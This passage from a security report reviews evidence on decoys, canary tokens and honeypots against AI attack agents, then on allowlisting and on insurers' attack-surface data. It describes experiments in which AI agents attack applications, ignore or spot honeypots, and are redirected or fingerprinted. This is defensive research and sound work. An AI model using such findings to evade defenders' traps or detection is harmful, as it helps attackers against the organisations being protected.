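The team also made canary tokens that could distinguish a model from a person. They inserted special characters into a password so that a model and a person would copy it differently. When someone used the password, the defender could tell whether a model or a person had copied it.

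Ayzenshteyn and colleagues developed the techniques on GPT-4o and also tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. They report protecting all 11 of their practice machines. They assumed that no person would step in when an agent got stuck, which makes the traps look more effective than they would be against an attacker who checks on the agent. They expected later models to have the same weaknesses, which they attributed to the way language models are built and trained.

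Newer models have largely overcome the fixed traps. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed 13 traps of the kinds used in Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap* around 15 web applications with known flaws. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3 three attempts at attacking each application. Of the 60 combinations of model and application, the models succeeded in 29 without the traps and 29 with them.

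The agents' records show that they ignored six of the traps because the text was unrelated to what they were trying. They followed up five others but dropped them after one or two checks. The last two slightly distorted what the agents read, but the agents corrected for this and continued with an exploit that already worked.

Pasquini and Reworr, who had worked on the two early systems, have also moved away from planted instructions because models increasingly resist them. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), they and their colleagues built fake services that require an agent to do useful-looking work, such as writing a change record before it receives a credential. They used what the agents wrote and declared to identify the model from 15 candidates, and were correct about 90% of the time. This helps a defender learn which model is attacking but doesn't stop the attack.

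### Decoys that respond to the attacker

AgentSnare replaces fixed traps with a fake server that grows as the agent explores it. If the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent has already seen. Another program records every invented fact so that later answers agree with earlier ones. The four models compromised none of the 60 real targets when this decoy was in place. They compromised 19 when the decoy was Cowrie, an older honeypot with a fixed set of fake files.

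AgentSnare worked every time in the test, but it left the real applications as vulnerable as before. It absorbed about half of the agents' actions, and each attempt was limited to 200 actions. An attacker allowed more actions would have more chances to return to the real target, so AgentSnare slows attacks but can't be relied on to prevent them.

*AgentTrap* (2026) shows a much smaller benefit than AgentSnare. It placed a decoy entrance beside a real one and gave eight agents misleading feedback that changed with their behaviour. The success rate of attacks on the real target fell from 95.8% to 79.2%. The difference may have a lot to do with the targets, since an agent that can find a real way in almost every time has little reason to explore a fake one.

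Another approach diverts attackers from the real target. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used a model to read an application's source code, predict where attackers would strike, and plan fake pages and credentials. When a visitor touched a fake item or attacked a predicted weak point, a router sent all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

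| Experiment | Attacker | Real targets compromised, no deception | With deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSnare, fixed traps | Four models | 29 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| AgentSnare, growing decoy | Four models | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| AgentTrap | Eight agents | 95.8% | 79.2% |
| Roh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues, new tasks | ARTEX | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

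ARTEX is an attack framework that coordinates several AI agents, here running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the first set, only 31 of its 40 runs against the deception were valid, but none of the recorded invalid runs compromised the target either. The result on new tasks matters more than the result on the original 40, because the team had developed the defence on those 40.

ARTEX often had a working exploit but used it on the copy, so the deception redirected the attack without making the flaw harder to exploit. ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, which suggests that stronger models are harder to fool, although the two attackers also had different instructions and tools.

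How much the deception itself contributed is less clear. The router identified the attacker from an attack on a predicted weak point in 17 of ARTEX's 31 valid runs on the original tasks, and from a fake page or other decoy in the other 14. Roh and colleagues didn't test a router that simply blocked the same visitors. Blocking might have protected the real application equally well, though attackers would know they had been blocked and could return under another identity.

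Neither Roh's team nor the AgentSnare team tested GPT-6 Astra or a Mythos model as the attacker, so the evidence that well-made decoys can mislead AI does not cover the models that did best in the laboratory and range tests.

### Separating detection from prevention

Ghifiardi ran the missing comparison on a small scale, using a records service whose debugging page leaked a real key. The first version left the page as it was, the second removed it, and the third replaced the real key with a canary key. Anyone who used the canary key lost access to the service for 15 minutes.

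The attacker, a model with 4 billion parameters, made 20 attempts at each version. It stole the records in every attempt when the real key was available and in none of the attempts at the other two versions. The canary key caused the attacker to lose access in 19 of 20 sessions. Removing the leak had already prevented the theft, so the canary key added only detection.

In this setup, there was nothing for the token to prevent because the attacker had no other route to the records. On a real network, an intruder usually has other routes, and cutting off access early could close them. The comparison is still a useful correction to experiments in which decoys are added and weaknesses fixed at the same time, and the whole improvement is attributed to the decoys.

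### Three ways to fail

The simplest failure is that the intruder never touches the token. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left a fake backup file and a fake internal service beside the leaking page. A somewhat larger model ignored both and used the real key to steal the records in six requests. There was only one session with each of the two kinds of decoy, but the result is consistent with that of the agents that ignored AgentSnare's fixed traps. Tokens should therefore go where intruders are likely to look for something they need, such as in scripts and command histories, which they search for passwords.

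An attacker may also recognise the deception. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested three downloadable models against common open-source honeypots. The models identified 19% of the honeypots unaided and 97% when their instructions explained the usual clues. They wrongly flagged a real service 0.7% of the time. The clues appeared about equally often in both conditions, so the unaided models mainly lacked an explanation of what the clues meant.

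That is a serious problem for anyone who installs a popular honeypot with its standard settings, but it is weaker evidence against decoys made for a particular network. Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSnare against Rouxii, using GPT-5.4. Rouxii compromised none of the 15 applications, compared with three with no defence. It was more cautious about fake evidence than the unwarned agent but still spent about 40% of its actions in the decoy.

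An attacker may also recognise a decoy too late, because an agent that has to connect to a machine to find out whether it is fake sets off the alarm by connecting. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can use their budget effectively by skipping machines they suspect, which saves effort but doesn't undo an alarm. Tokens are most vulnerable when their name or format gives them away before anyone uses them. A fake password that looks like the organisation's real ones is harder to dismiss, because trying it is the surest way to check whether it is real.

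The third danger is that the intruder finishes before anyone responds. Ghifiardi's larger model stole the records in about a minute, too fast for a person to intervene. An automatic response can be fast enough. In a cloud test, the service refused the attacker's next request within 303 milliseconds of a honeypot alarm, while a legitimate user's 100 requests all succeeded. Roh's router typically identified ARTEX within 20 to 27 seconds, but in two of the 31 runs, several attack requests reached the real application before it did so.

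Attackers usually take longer to cross a whole network than to compromise a single web application. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardened range took about five hours, which would give someone on duty time to act on an early alarm.

False alarms do more harm when the response is automatic, especially if a legitimate AI agent triggers the decoy. Ghifiardi's block limits the harm by expiring after 15 minutes, whereas Roh's router never returned a wrongly identified visitor to the real service. An organisation could reasonably block a machine automatically for a short time and have a person decide what happens next.

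### Trials in real organisations

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out to collect national evidence on where deception is useful and how well it works, as Greenberg reported for the news site DIGIT. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that its pilot included 121 UK organisations and 14 suppliers. The NCSC found that deception could help organisations see activity on many kinds of system, including old ones, but that its results were not always easy to measure.

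The trials also exposed practical problems. Suppliers use terms inconsistently, so buyers struggle to compare products. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* warns that badly configured tools can miss attackers, create openings for them or give defenders a false sense of security. According to *Cyber Deception in Practice* (2025), most organisations prefer to keep their deception secret, although the NCSC says that public knowledge of it can disrupt attackers. That claim is consistent with Tularosa, where decoys worked at least as well after a warning. But Rouxii's results are a good reason to announce only that decoys exist, without naming the product.

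The NCSC concluded that there is a strong case for wider use of deception, and it plans further guidance. Its published findings support deception as a way to detect intruders, but include no figure for how much sooner participants detected them.

A smaller field test also can't show how much sooner decoys help defenders detect an intruder. The Washington think tank FDD (2021) tested decoys with a small non-profit for one week, but it cites an average detection time of 150 days.

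Several of the experiments found fewer successful attacks, but none of these studies shows that organisations with canary tokens or decoys suffer fewer breaches. Showing this would take a large trial. If 5% of organisations have a serious breach each year and tokens halve that rate, a trial would need about 1,800 organisations, half of them with tokens, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. If tokens cut the rate only from 5% to 4%, it would need about 13,500. It is easier to test whether tokens lead to earlier detection, because a defender can hire testers to break in at unannounced times and measure how long they go unnoticed with and without tokens.

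## Reconstructed incidents: application allowlisting

Most of the evidence for application allowlisting comes from investigators judging whether it would have stopped past intrusions, rather than from trials. Australia's cyber security agency, for example, concluded that four controls, including allowlisting, would have prevented at least 85% of the intrusions it responded to in 2010. Such judgements are based on real attacks on real networks, but investigators can't rerun the incidents to check them.

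### How the list works

Allowlisting lets a program run only if a rule approves it, whereas antivirus software blocks only the programs it recognises as harmful. Suppose an employee opens an email attachment that saves a new program on the laptop and tries to start it. The allowlisting software checks the file against its rules and blocks it if none of them approves it, even if the malware is so new that no antivirus company has a copy.

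*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for NIST, the US standards agency, describes the main kinds of allowlisting rule. "Whitelisting" is an older name for allowlisting.

| Rule | What it approves | Upkeep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | One exact version of one file | A new entry for every changed file | Old entries keep vulnerable versions approved until someone removes them |
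| Publisher | Any file with a software maker's digital signature | Little, unless the maker changes its signing key | Old, vulnerable versions have a valid signature too |
| Location | Anything in a given folder | Little | Anyone who can save files in the folder can run anything |

A hash is a short fingerprint of the file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, so a rule based on the hash is the most exact kind and also the most laborious.

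Allowlisting rules that rely only on file names are useless, because an attacker can give malware the name of an approved program. The Australian Signals Directorate (2011, last updated 2023) rejects such rules. Its sample location rules for Windows approve everything in the main program and system folders, except subfolders such as those for temporary files and scheduled tasks. Malware running under an ordinary user's account can often save files in such subfolders, and without the exceptions those files could run.

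Updates cause most of the work of maintaining an allowlist. If an organisation approves 200 programs by hash, and each gets a monthly update with 20 changed files, someone has to add 4,000 entries a month. If the entries are late, the patched programs don't start. Most products therefore let administrators name trusted updaters, such as the organisation's patching tool, and automatically approve any file those updaters install.

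A script is a file of commands that another program, the interpreter, reads and carries out. A product that checks only programs will approve the interpreter and never check the script, so scripts need a separate check. Some products can approve scripts individually, but others can only allow or block every script of a given type.

Organisations usually start in audit mode, which logs unapproved programs but still lets them run. Administrators use the log to correct the rules before blocking begins. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that allowlisting needs dedicated staff, as antivirus software does in a large organisation. They consider it most practical on centrally managed machines that run the same programs every day. Industrial control systems often fit that description, but wrongly blocking a program there could interrupt a physical process.

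### Australia's 85%

The Australian figure was originally 70%. *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2010), published by the Defence Signals Directorate (now the Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD), ranked 35 controls and stated that the first four could have prevented at least 70% of the targeted intrusions the agency responded to in 2009. The agency based the ranking on its analysis of incidents and on weaknesses it found when testing government networks.

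The Defence Signals Directorate's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2011) repeated this figure and added one of at least 85% for 2010. The top four controls were now, in order, patching applications, patching operating systems, limiting administrator accounts, and allowlisting. Allowlisting had a high set-up cost and medium user resistance, but it was the only one of the 35 controls that the agency rated as a definite help at every stage of an intrusion, from running the first malicious code to spreading through the network and stealing data.

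Later publications kept the 85% figure but changed what it described. The Defence Signals Directorate's *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012) put allowlisting first and gave the figure as at least 85% for 2011, but specified that these intrusions had involved "unsophisticated techniques". The 2014 edition, from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), no longer tied the figure to a particular year. ASD's *‘Top 4’ strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions*, which explains why the government made the four controls compulsory for its agencies, applies the 85% to intrusion techniques instead of intrusions. iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies* repeated that version when ASD expanded the list to the Essential Eight.

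The percentage of techniques that controls stop can be very different from the percentage of intrusions they stop. Suppose attackers use 20 techniques and the controls stop 17 of them, or 85%. If half of all intrusions rely only on the other three, the controls stop just half of the intrusions.

The 2010, 2011 and 2012 documents don't list the cases, give the number of intrusions in each year or separate the effects of the four controls, so readers can't tell how much allowlisting contributed. The 85% figure could be correct even if patching and fewer administrator accounts would have stopped nearly all of those intrusions. ASD had handled thousands of intrusions by 2012, so its judgement deserves some weight as expert opinion, but it isn't a measurement that others can check.

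### Britain's reconstructions

Researchers in Britain have published more detail on how they reached their results in studies of Cyber Essentials, a government scheme that certifies organisations with five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. Allowlisting is one accepted way to provide the malware protection, so these studies test it only indirectly.

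In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University judged that the scheme's controls fully dealt with 131 of 200 published vulnerabilities from 2013 and 2014. Because they sampled vulnerabilities rather than attacks, the result favours patching.

Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from real attacks in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*. A security company gave them reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each incident, one researcher drew a tree linking the final damage to the events that led to it, and marked where a control could have broken a link. A second researcher reviewed the tree, and a third helped settle disagreements.

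One tree covers an attack with the Black Basta ransomware. Malicious code ran through PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows. The attackers then created accounts, switched off the built-in antivirus software, spread to other machines and encrypted files. The researchers judged that secure configuration could have stopped the PowerShell step, access control could have stopped the new accounts, and a firewall could have blocked the incoming remote desktop connection.

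Across all 45 incidents, they credited the controls as follows.

| Control | Part of Cyber Essentials? | Incidents where it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Yes | 39 |
| Secure configuration | Yes | 39 |
| Logging and monitoring | No | 26 |
| Malware protection | Yes | 25 |
| Staff education | No | 23 |
| User access control | Yes | 22 |
| Security policy | No | 20 |
| Security updates | Yes | 19 |
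| Encryption | No | 9 |

A control gets credit here for blocking a single step, even if the attackers could have continued by another route. The researchers also judged that the scheme's controls alone would have been enough at the earliest step of the attack in 25 incidents, and that 19 others would have also needed extra controls such as staff education. For the whole first phase of the attack, they judged the scheme alone to be enough in only 17 incidents.

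According to the study's incident-by-incident table, the scheme alone would have stopped the earliest step in 12 of the 13 incidents labelled as exploitation of a vulnerability, but in only 1 of the 15 labelled as phishing. The first result seems only partly encouraging for defenders who worry about AI-written exploits. The 13 incidents included well-known flaws, such as the Log4j flaw in a widely used logging component, and in most of them the researchers credited security updates, which would not help against a zero-day.

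### Who can check the claims

Badva and colleagues published a row for every incident, so readers can check their totals, though not the confidential reports behind them. Promoters of other control lists have published less detail. *A Critical View on CIS Controls* (Groš, 2019) examined the claims made for the 20 controls that CIS then listed. One claim was that the US State Department had compared the controls with 3,085 attacks from 2009 and found "remarkable alignment". Groš objected that nobody had published the results for the individual attacks, or explained what alignment meant and how it was measured.

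Another widely copied claim was that the department's programme had cut "vulnerability-based risk" by 88% across 85,000 systems, again without data or a definition of the term. Groš concluded that none of the claims could be independently verified and pointed out that they had not been retested as attacks changed.

His criticism applies equally to the Australian figure. A government has good reasons not to name the departments that attackers broke into, but it could publish an anonymous table like the one in the British study.

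### What hindsight leaves out

Publishing the data would not solve the deeper problem that attackers adapt. If allowlisting had blocked the malware, the intruder might have used PowerShell or a stolen password instead. Suppose four controls would have blocked 85% of past intrusions if the attackers had not changed their methods. If half of the blocked attackers had then succeeded another way, the controls would have prevented only 42.5% of the intrusions. If four in five had, the controls would have prevented 17%.

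Attackers can probably adapt with less effort now. When patches blocked the AI attacker in one cyber-range trial, it guessed a default password. Some human attackers would give up at that point and choose an easier victim, so blocking a step still has some value. But the percentage of reconstructed incidents that allowlisting would have stopped is closer to an upper limit on its future effect than to a forecast.

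Investigators also tend to assume that a control works as designed, but an organisation may leave allowlisting in audit mode or exempt the servers that are hardest to manage.

Knowing how the attack unfolded makes it easier to see where a control belonged. In the British study, the second researcher reviewed the first one's trees instead of drawing new ones, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would independently credit the same control. In a stricter test, separate teams would choose the controls from a description of the organisation before they learned about the attack.

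The incidents are also a selective sample. Only 35% of Australian government bodies in ASD's latest survey said they report at least half of the incidents they observe to ASD, and undetected intrusions go unreported. Stealthy intruders who avoid new malware are probably missing from the sample more often than noisy ones, which would make allowlisting look better than it is. Insurers can avoid part of this problem by comparing claims from certified and uncertified firms.

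### Attacks that use approved programs

Intruders can avoid malware by using programs already on the machine, a technique called living off the land. Windows comes with many tools that administrators need and most allowlists approve by default. In the Black Basta attack, the intruders used PowerShell and PsExec, a Microsoft tool for running commands on other computers.

ASD recommends also blocking the programs on Microsoft's list of approved software that attackers are known to misuse. This closes many familiar gaps, but it partly returns to the antivirus approach because it blocks only tools that someone has already recognised as dangerous. An organisation also can't block the tools its own administrators rely on, such as Velociraptor, which the AI attacker repeatedly took over in the cyber-range trials.

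Drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware, can do even more damage because many run inside the kernel. An intruder with administrator rights can install an old driver that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. A publisher rule will allow the driver, and the intruder can then exploit the flaw to control the kernel and switch off security software. Microsoft also publishes a blocklist for such drivers, but the Australian Signals Directorate's *Application control* requires it only at maturity level 3, the highest in the Essential Eight.

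An intruder who compromises a software maker can get malware approved without breaking any allowlist rule. The NotPetya malware spread in 2017 through an update to MEDoc, a tax accounting program. If an organisation has made such a program a trusted updater, its allowlist will approve whatever the update installs. Hash rules would block the new files until an administrator approved them, but most administrators would approve an update that came from the real supplier.

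Finally, allowlisting can miss an exploit that runs inside an approved program. Sedgewick and colleagues note that most allowlisting products check files in storage and don't protect programs in memory. If a malicious web page takes over an approved browser, the attacker's code can run as part of the browser without any new file to check.

### New malware and new exploits

AI therefore affects allowlisting in two different ways. It makes new malware easy to produce, but this hardly matters to an organisation with strict rules. If a model writes 1,000 variants of a program, antivirus software may miss some, but an allowlist blocks them all because no rule approves them. Sedgewick and colleagues made the same point in 2015 about malware that attackers customise for each victim.

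AI-written exploits are more dangerous because they may never need to start an unapproved program. The models in ExploitGym took over software that was already running, so exploit mitigations and sandboxes have to deal with the takeover.

Even then, the allowlist limits what the intruder can do next. Code that exists only in memory disappears when the machine restarts. Intruders usually get around this by saving a program that the system starts automatically, but strict rules would block that program. The intruder then has to repeat the exploit, steal a password or work with approved tools. A person who depends on a familiar set of hacking programs may lose a lot of time, but an AI agent will probably lose less because it can write new commands for whatever tools it finds.

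Allowlisting thus almost always stops an unapproved file from running, but it only slows an intruder who can manage without one. It does very little against someone who logs in with a stolen password and copies documents by ordinary means.

The Australian government has responded to new AI models mainly by repeating its existing advice. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Home Affairs told agencies they didn't need the most advanced models to stay protected and referred them to the Essential Eight and the Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD) security manual. ASD (2026) also described its advice as largely unchanged. This is sensible for new malware but less reassuring for zero-days, because two of the eight strategies are patching.

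### How many government bodies meet the standard

The Essential Eight include patching, allowlisting, limits on administrator accounts, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), restrictions on Microsoft Office macros, safer application settings and regular backups. Since July 2022, Australia has required most central government bodies to reach at least Level 2 on all eight.

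Many federal bodies subject to the requirement haven't met it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) covers 180 of the country's 194 federal bodies, including some to which the requirement doesn't apply. Only 22% of the 180 had reached Level 2 on every strategy, up from 15% a year earlier.

| Strategy | At Level 2 or higher, 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
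|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlisting | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Patching applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Limiting administrator accounts | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Restricting Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |

The share of agencies meeting the allowlisting standard fell by 21 percentage points after 2022–23, but the standard had also become stricter. In November 2023, ASD moved Microsoft's blocklist for misused programs from Level 3 to Level 2, because attackers were increasingly using legitimate software already on their targets' systems. It also introduced yearly reviews of the rules. The drop therefore doesn't mean that agencies switched allowlisting off. It suggests that roughly a fifth of them had met the old standard but not the new one. This is also some of the best evidence that attackers adapt, since ASD had to change the control to keep up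 with them.

These figures come from the bodies' own survey answers, so an independent audit might find lower rates. Of the bodies surveyed, 59% said old technology had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight. The survey can't show whether the controls reduced intrusions. ASD responded to 408 incidents reported by federal bodies in 2024–25, compared with 406 the year before, but most incidents may never be reported to ASD.

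Australia is now replacing the Essential Eight, a plan iTnews reported in *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) launched the successor on 15 October 2026 in *ASD Essentials*, with separate guidance for office networks, industrial systems and cloud services. ASD will maintain both frameworks during the transition. According to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*, organisations will report on each security area separately, so future results may be hard to compare with these.

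## Insurance and breach records: reduced attack surface

Insurers know which of their customers had a costly incident and which didn't, so they can compare thousands of organisations. In their records and in academic studies, a small attack surface is associated with fewer incidents more consistently than any other control. It is harder to tell how much of the difference the small attack surface causes.

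### What the work involves

An organisation that wants to expose less must first find out what it exposes. A scanner tries every port on each of the organisation's public internet addresses and lists the services that respond. Someone then has to work out who owns each service and whether outsiders need it. A shop's website has to stay public, but its admin page usually doesn't, and a firewall can limit that page to staff on the internal network.

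Administrators can also turn off unused features in the programs they keep, delete the accounts of people who have left and retire software that its maker no longer supports. Some replace an on-site remote-access device with a provider's service. The organisation then has no remote-access device of its own for attackers to find, but it depends on the provider's equipment.

Apple's Lockdown Mode does something similar for people who expect to be targets of spyware. It blocks video calls from strangers and most kinds of message attachment, and turns off some complicated web features, including the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Mythos Preview exploited flaws in the equivalent compiler in Chrome's V8. Attackers can't exploit such flaws when the compiler is off, but some websites work badly in this mode. Insurance data cover organisations, so they don't show how well the mode works.

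Removing a service removes every flaw in it, including those nobody has found yet. Suppose each exposed service has a 5% chance a year of giving an attacker a way in, independently of the others. An organisation with 20 such services then has a 64% chance of at least one break-in a year, and one with five has a 23% chance. If AI doubles the risk per service to 10%, the figures become 88% and 41%, so the organisation with five services is still less likely to be broken into than the one with 20 was at the 5% rate.

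### What 18 studies found

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, collected 18 studies that compared security controls with real incidents, 11 from industry and 7 from universities. Together, the studies measured 128 relationships between a control and an outcome. They differed too much to average their results, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top. Attack surface came first and patching speed second.

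"Attack surface" meant something different in almost every study, though. One counted open ports at large American companies, another looked at file-sharing programs, and a third examined whether firms used "hardening techniques". The review therefore supports the general aim of reducing attack surface better than it supports any particular step.

Organisations also can't remove much of their attack surface. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, such as phishing sites on its servers. Dozens of security measures explained only another 3%. Hosting companies are an extreme case because their customers run the websites, but a bigger organisation has more to attack whatever its administrators do.

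Woods and Seymour both held posts at Coalition, an American cyber insurer that supplied some of the evidence. They take comfort that their top two controls are routine tasks, not products. That is a fair point, although Coalition sells a risk management platform and scans its customers' internet-facing systems. A more serious problem is that most of the studies relied on external scans, which can easily test open ports but can hardly test internal controls. A control may therefore be missing from the top of the ranking because few people have studied it.

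### Multi-factor authentication as a yardstick

The data on multi-factor authentication (MFA) is unusually good because Microsoft and Google could track individual accounts. In Microsoft's study of accounts in its cloud login system, which Woods and Seymour include in their review, MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. A dedicated app protected accounts better than codes sent by text message. Google found that prompts on a user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks.

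MFA's benefit looks much smaller for whole organisations. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the large insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compares questionnaire answers with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. Organisations without broad MFA were 1.44 times as likely to have a claim, or to notify their insurer of a possible one, as those that required it for remote logins, administrators and their most sensitive data.

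The two results can both be right. Suppose 30% of an organisation's incidents start with stolen passwords. If MFA stops 99% of those and none of the rest, total incidents fall by about 30%, which is a ratio of 1.4. The close match with Marsh McLennan's figure is partly luck, but 30% is a realistic share, since 27% of the ransomware cases in Coalition's 2025 data started with stolen credentials.

Gaps in coverage also make MFA less effective. If MFA protects 180 of a company's 200 accounts, and attackers try all of them equally often, it cuts account compromises by 89% instead of 99%. The reduction is smaller if attackers can find the 20 unprotected accounts. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that MFA had become almost universal by the time of a later Marsh McLennan study, so it distinguished safer firms from riskier ones less than it used to. Yet in 43.9% of the 2025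 incidents in Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), attackers got in through a valid account that had no MFA. Rapid7, a security company, draws its data from different organisations than Marsh McLennan does, but the contrast suggests that many firms with MFA don't have it everywhere.

Microsoft's figure comes from a study of its own product, and the company might not have published a bad result. The study covers accounts rather than losses, and MFA does not stop an exploit that works without a login.

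A control can be very effective at its specific task and still have a ratio of only 1.4 for the organisation as a whole. That is a reason to be suspicious of a ratio of four or five for another control.

### Exposed logins and remote-access devices

Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) provides the largest recent comparison, covering more than 100,000 policyholders during 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026), policyholders with a VPN login page open to the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident as those without one. Those with exposed remote desktop, which lets someone operate a computer from elsewhere, were three to eight times as likely to have an incident as those without it.

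At-Bay, another American cyber insurer, has data on the devices themselves, covering more than 100,000 policy years (a policy year is one customer insured for a year) from 2021 to early 2025, according to its *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*. At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) links VPN devices on a company's own premises to nearly four times the ransomware risk. TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools* puts the risk for organisations with Cisco and Citrix devices at 6.8 times that of organisations with no such device.

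The table sets these beside older results from Woods and Seymour's review.

| What the organisation had | Data | Outcome | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed VPN login page | Coalition, 2025 | Incident | 3 to 4 |
| Exposed remote desktop | Coalition, 2025 | Claim | 3 to 8 |
| VPN device on its premises | At-Bay, 2025 report | Ransomware | Nearly 4 |
| Cisco or Citrix VPN device | At-Bay, 2025 report | Ransomware | 6.8 |
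| Exposed Fortinet device | Coalition, 2023 report | Claim | 3 |
| Pulse Secure VPN software | BitSight, 2023 report | Ransomware | 2.6 |
| Software its maker no longer supports | Coalition, 2023 report | Claim | 3.7 |
| Own Exchange mail server, compared with Google's cloud email | At-Bay, 2023 report | Claim | 2.7 |

The absolute risk is lower than ratios like these may suggest. Coalition's policyholders made claims at a rate of 1.54% in 2025. If one in ten had an exposed VPN login page, and those policyholders were 3.5 times as likely to claim as the rest, the rates would be about 4.3% with the page and 1.2% without it. Even if the page caused the whole difference, about 32 organisations would have to close theirs to prevent one claim a year. Closing the page is still worthwhile for any firm that doesn't need it, since the average claim cost $116,000.

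Exposed services are more common among organisations that suffer attacks, and investigators' findings support a causal reading of that link, which is not true of most controls. Among Coalition's ransomware cases where investigators confirmed which technology the attackers had compromised, it was a VPN in 59% and remote desktop in 14%.

Removing that entry point doesn't prevent many of the losses insurers pay for, though. Hijacked email accounts and fraudulent transfers made up 58% of Coalition's claims, and a criminal can persuade an accountant to pay a false invoice without breaking into the network.

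### When the security device is the way in

Most of the products in the table are meant to make remote access safer. A VPN device lets a company put its internal services behind a single controlled entry point, but the device has to process incoming traffic before authenticating the sender. It also holds credentials and connects to the internal network, which is why UNC5221 targeted one.

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) shows that ransomware groups increasingly break in through VPNs. Among ransomware claims where At-Bay identified the way in, VPNs accounted for 38% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. The overall frequency of ransomware claims also rose by about a fifth between 2023 and 2025. Together, these figures imply that ransomware through VPNs became more than twice as common per policyholder. The decline of other routes may explain part of VPNs' rising share, since email,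 once a common route, led to no ransomware claims in 2025.

The criminal group Akira accounted for over 40% of ransomware claims by At-Bay's customers in 2025. From July that year, it attacked companies that had SonicWall firewalls and VPN devices, regardless of size or industry, and it often began encrypting within hours or minutes of getting in. SonicWall devices were present in 86% of Akira's attacks on At-Bay's customers.

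The brands that insurers and security firms single out as dangerous keep changing: Fortinet and Pulse Secure in 2023, Cisco and Citrix in early 2025, and SonicWall by the end of that year. Woods and Seymour concluded that a firm should choose the right VPN provider, but a buyer who followed the 2023 figures could easily have moved from Fortinet to SonicWall. Criminal groups gain most from flaws in widely used products, so last year's safe product may be a target next year. Having fewer VPN devices, and being ready to unplug the ones it keeps, protects an organisation for longer.

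Removing a VPN reduces risk only if nothing riskier replaces it. Many organisations without a VPN have no office network to reach, so their low claim rates don't show what would happen if a factory removed its VPN and let engineers connect by remote desktop over the open internet. Coalition's ratios suggest that this would be at least as risky as keeping the VPN.

### Hardening and patching speed

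Marsh McLennan's most quoted number is for hardening. Organisations that answered no to one question about hardening were 5.58 times as likely to have a claim or notify a possible one as organisations that answered yes. No other control in the study had a ratio above 2.92.

The question was whether software automatically applies approved settings to the organisation's computers and restores them if someone changes them. Such software helps keep unneeded features switched off, but that isn't the same as closing internet-facing services. 96% of organisations said yes. If 1,000 had answered and 2% of the yes group had a claim, a ratio of 5.58 would rest on four or five claims among the 40 that said no. In 2021, a company without such software was probably behind on many other things too.

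Marsh McLennan also asked about patching targets, and the answers contain an odd result.

| Target | Organisations with the target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Patch critical flaws within seven days | 53% | 1.57 |
| Patch high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |

Patching critical flaws quickly should matter more because they are more dangerous. The higher ratio for the next tier is probably partly a measure of good management, since any reasonably careful firm rushes critical patches but only a very well-run one also rushes the tier below. The patching times were also targets, and the questionnaire did not measure how often firms met them.

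Scans check security without relying on anyone's answers. In the data that Woods and Seymour reviewed, Coalition's policyholders with one unfixed critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and patching speed was the second-best predictor of claims in two studies by Marsh with scanning companies. Fast patching is clearly associated with fewer losses, but the estimated benefit varies widely with the method.

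Marsh McLennan repeated its research in 2025 with thousands of organisations. *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (Marsh, 2025) lists hardening first among the controls that rank ahead of incident planning, although another version of the announcement ranks incident planning one place higher and doesn't name hardening among the controls above it. The reported effects of other controls are modest. Organisations that rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, and those with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with other kinds of MFA. These differences are more believable than a factor of five, but hidden differences between firms could also more easily produce them.

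### How a useless control can look protective

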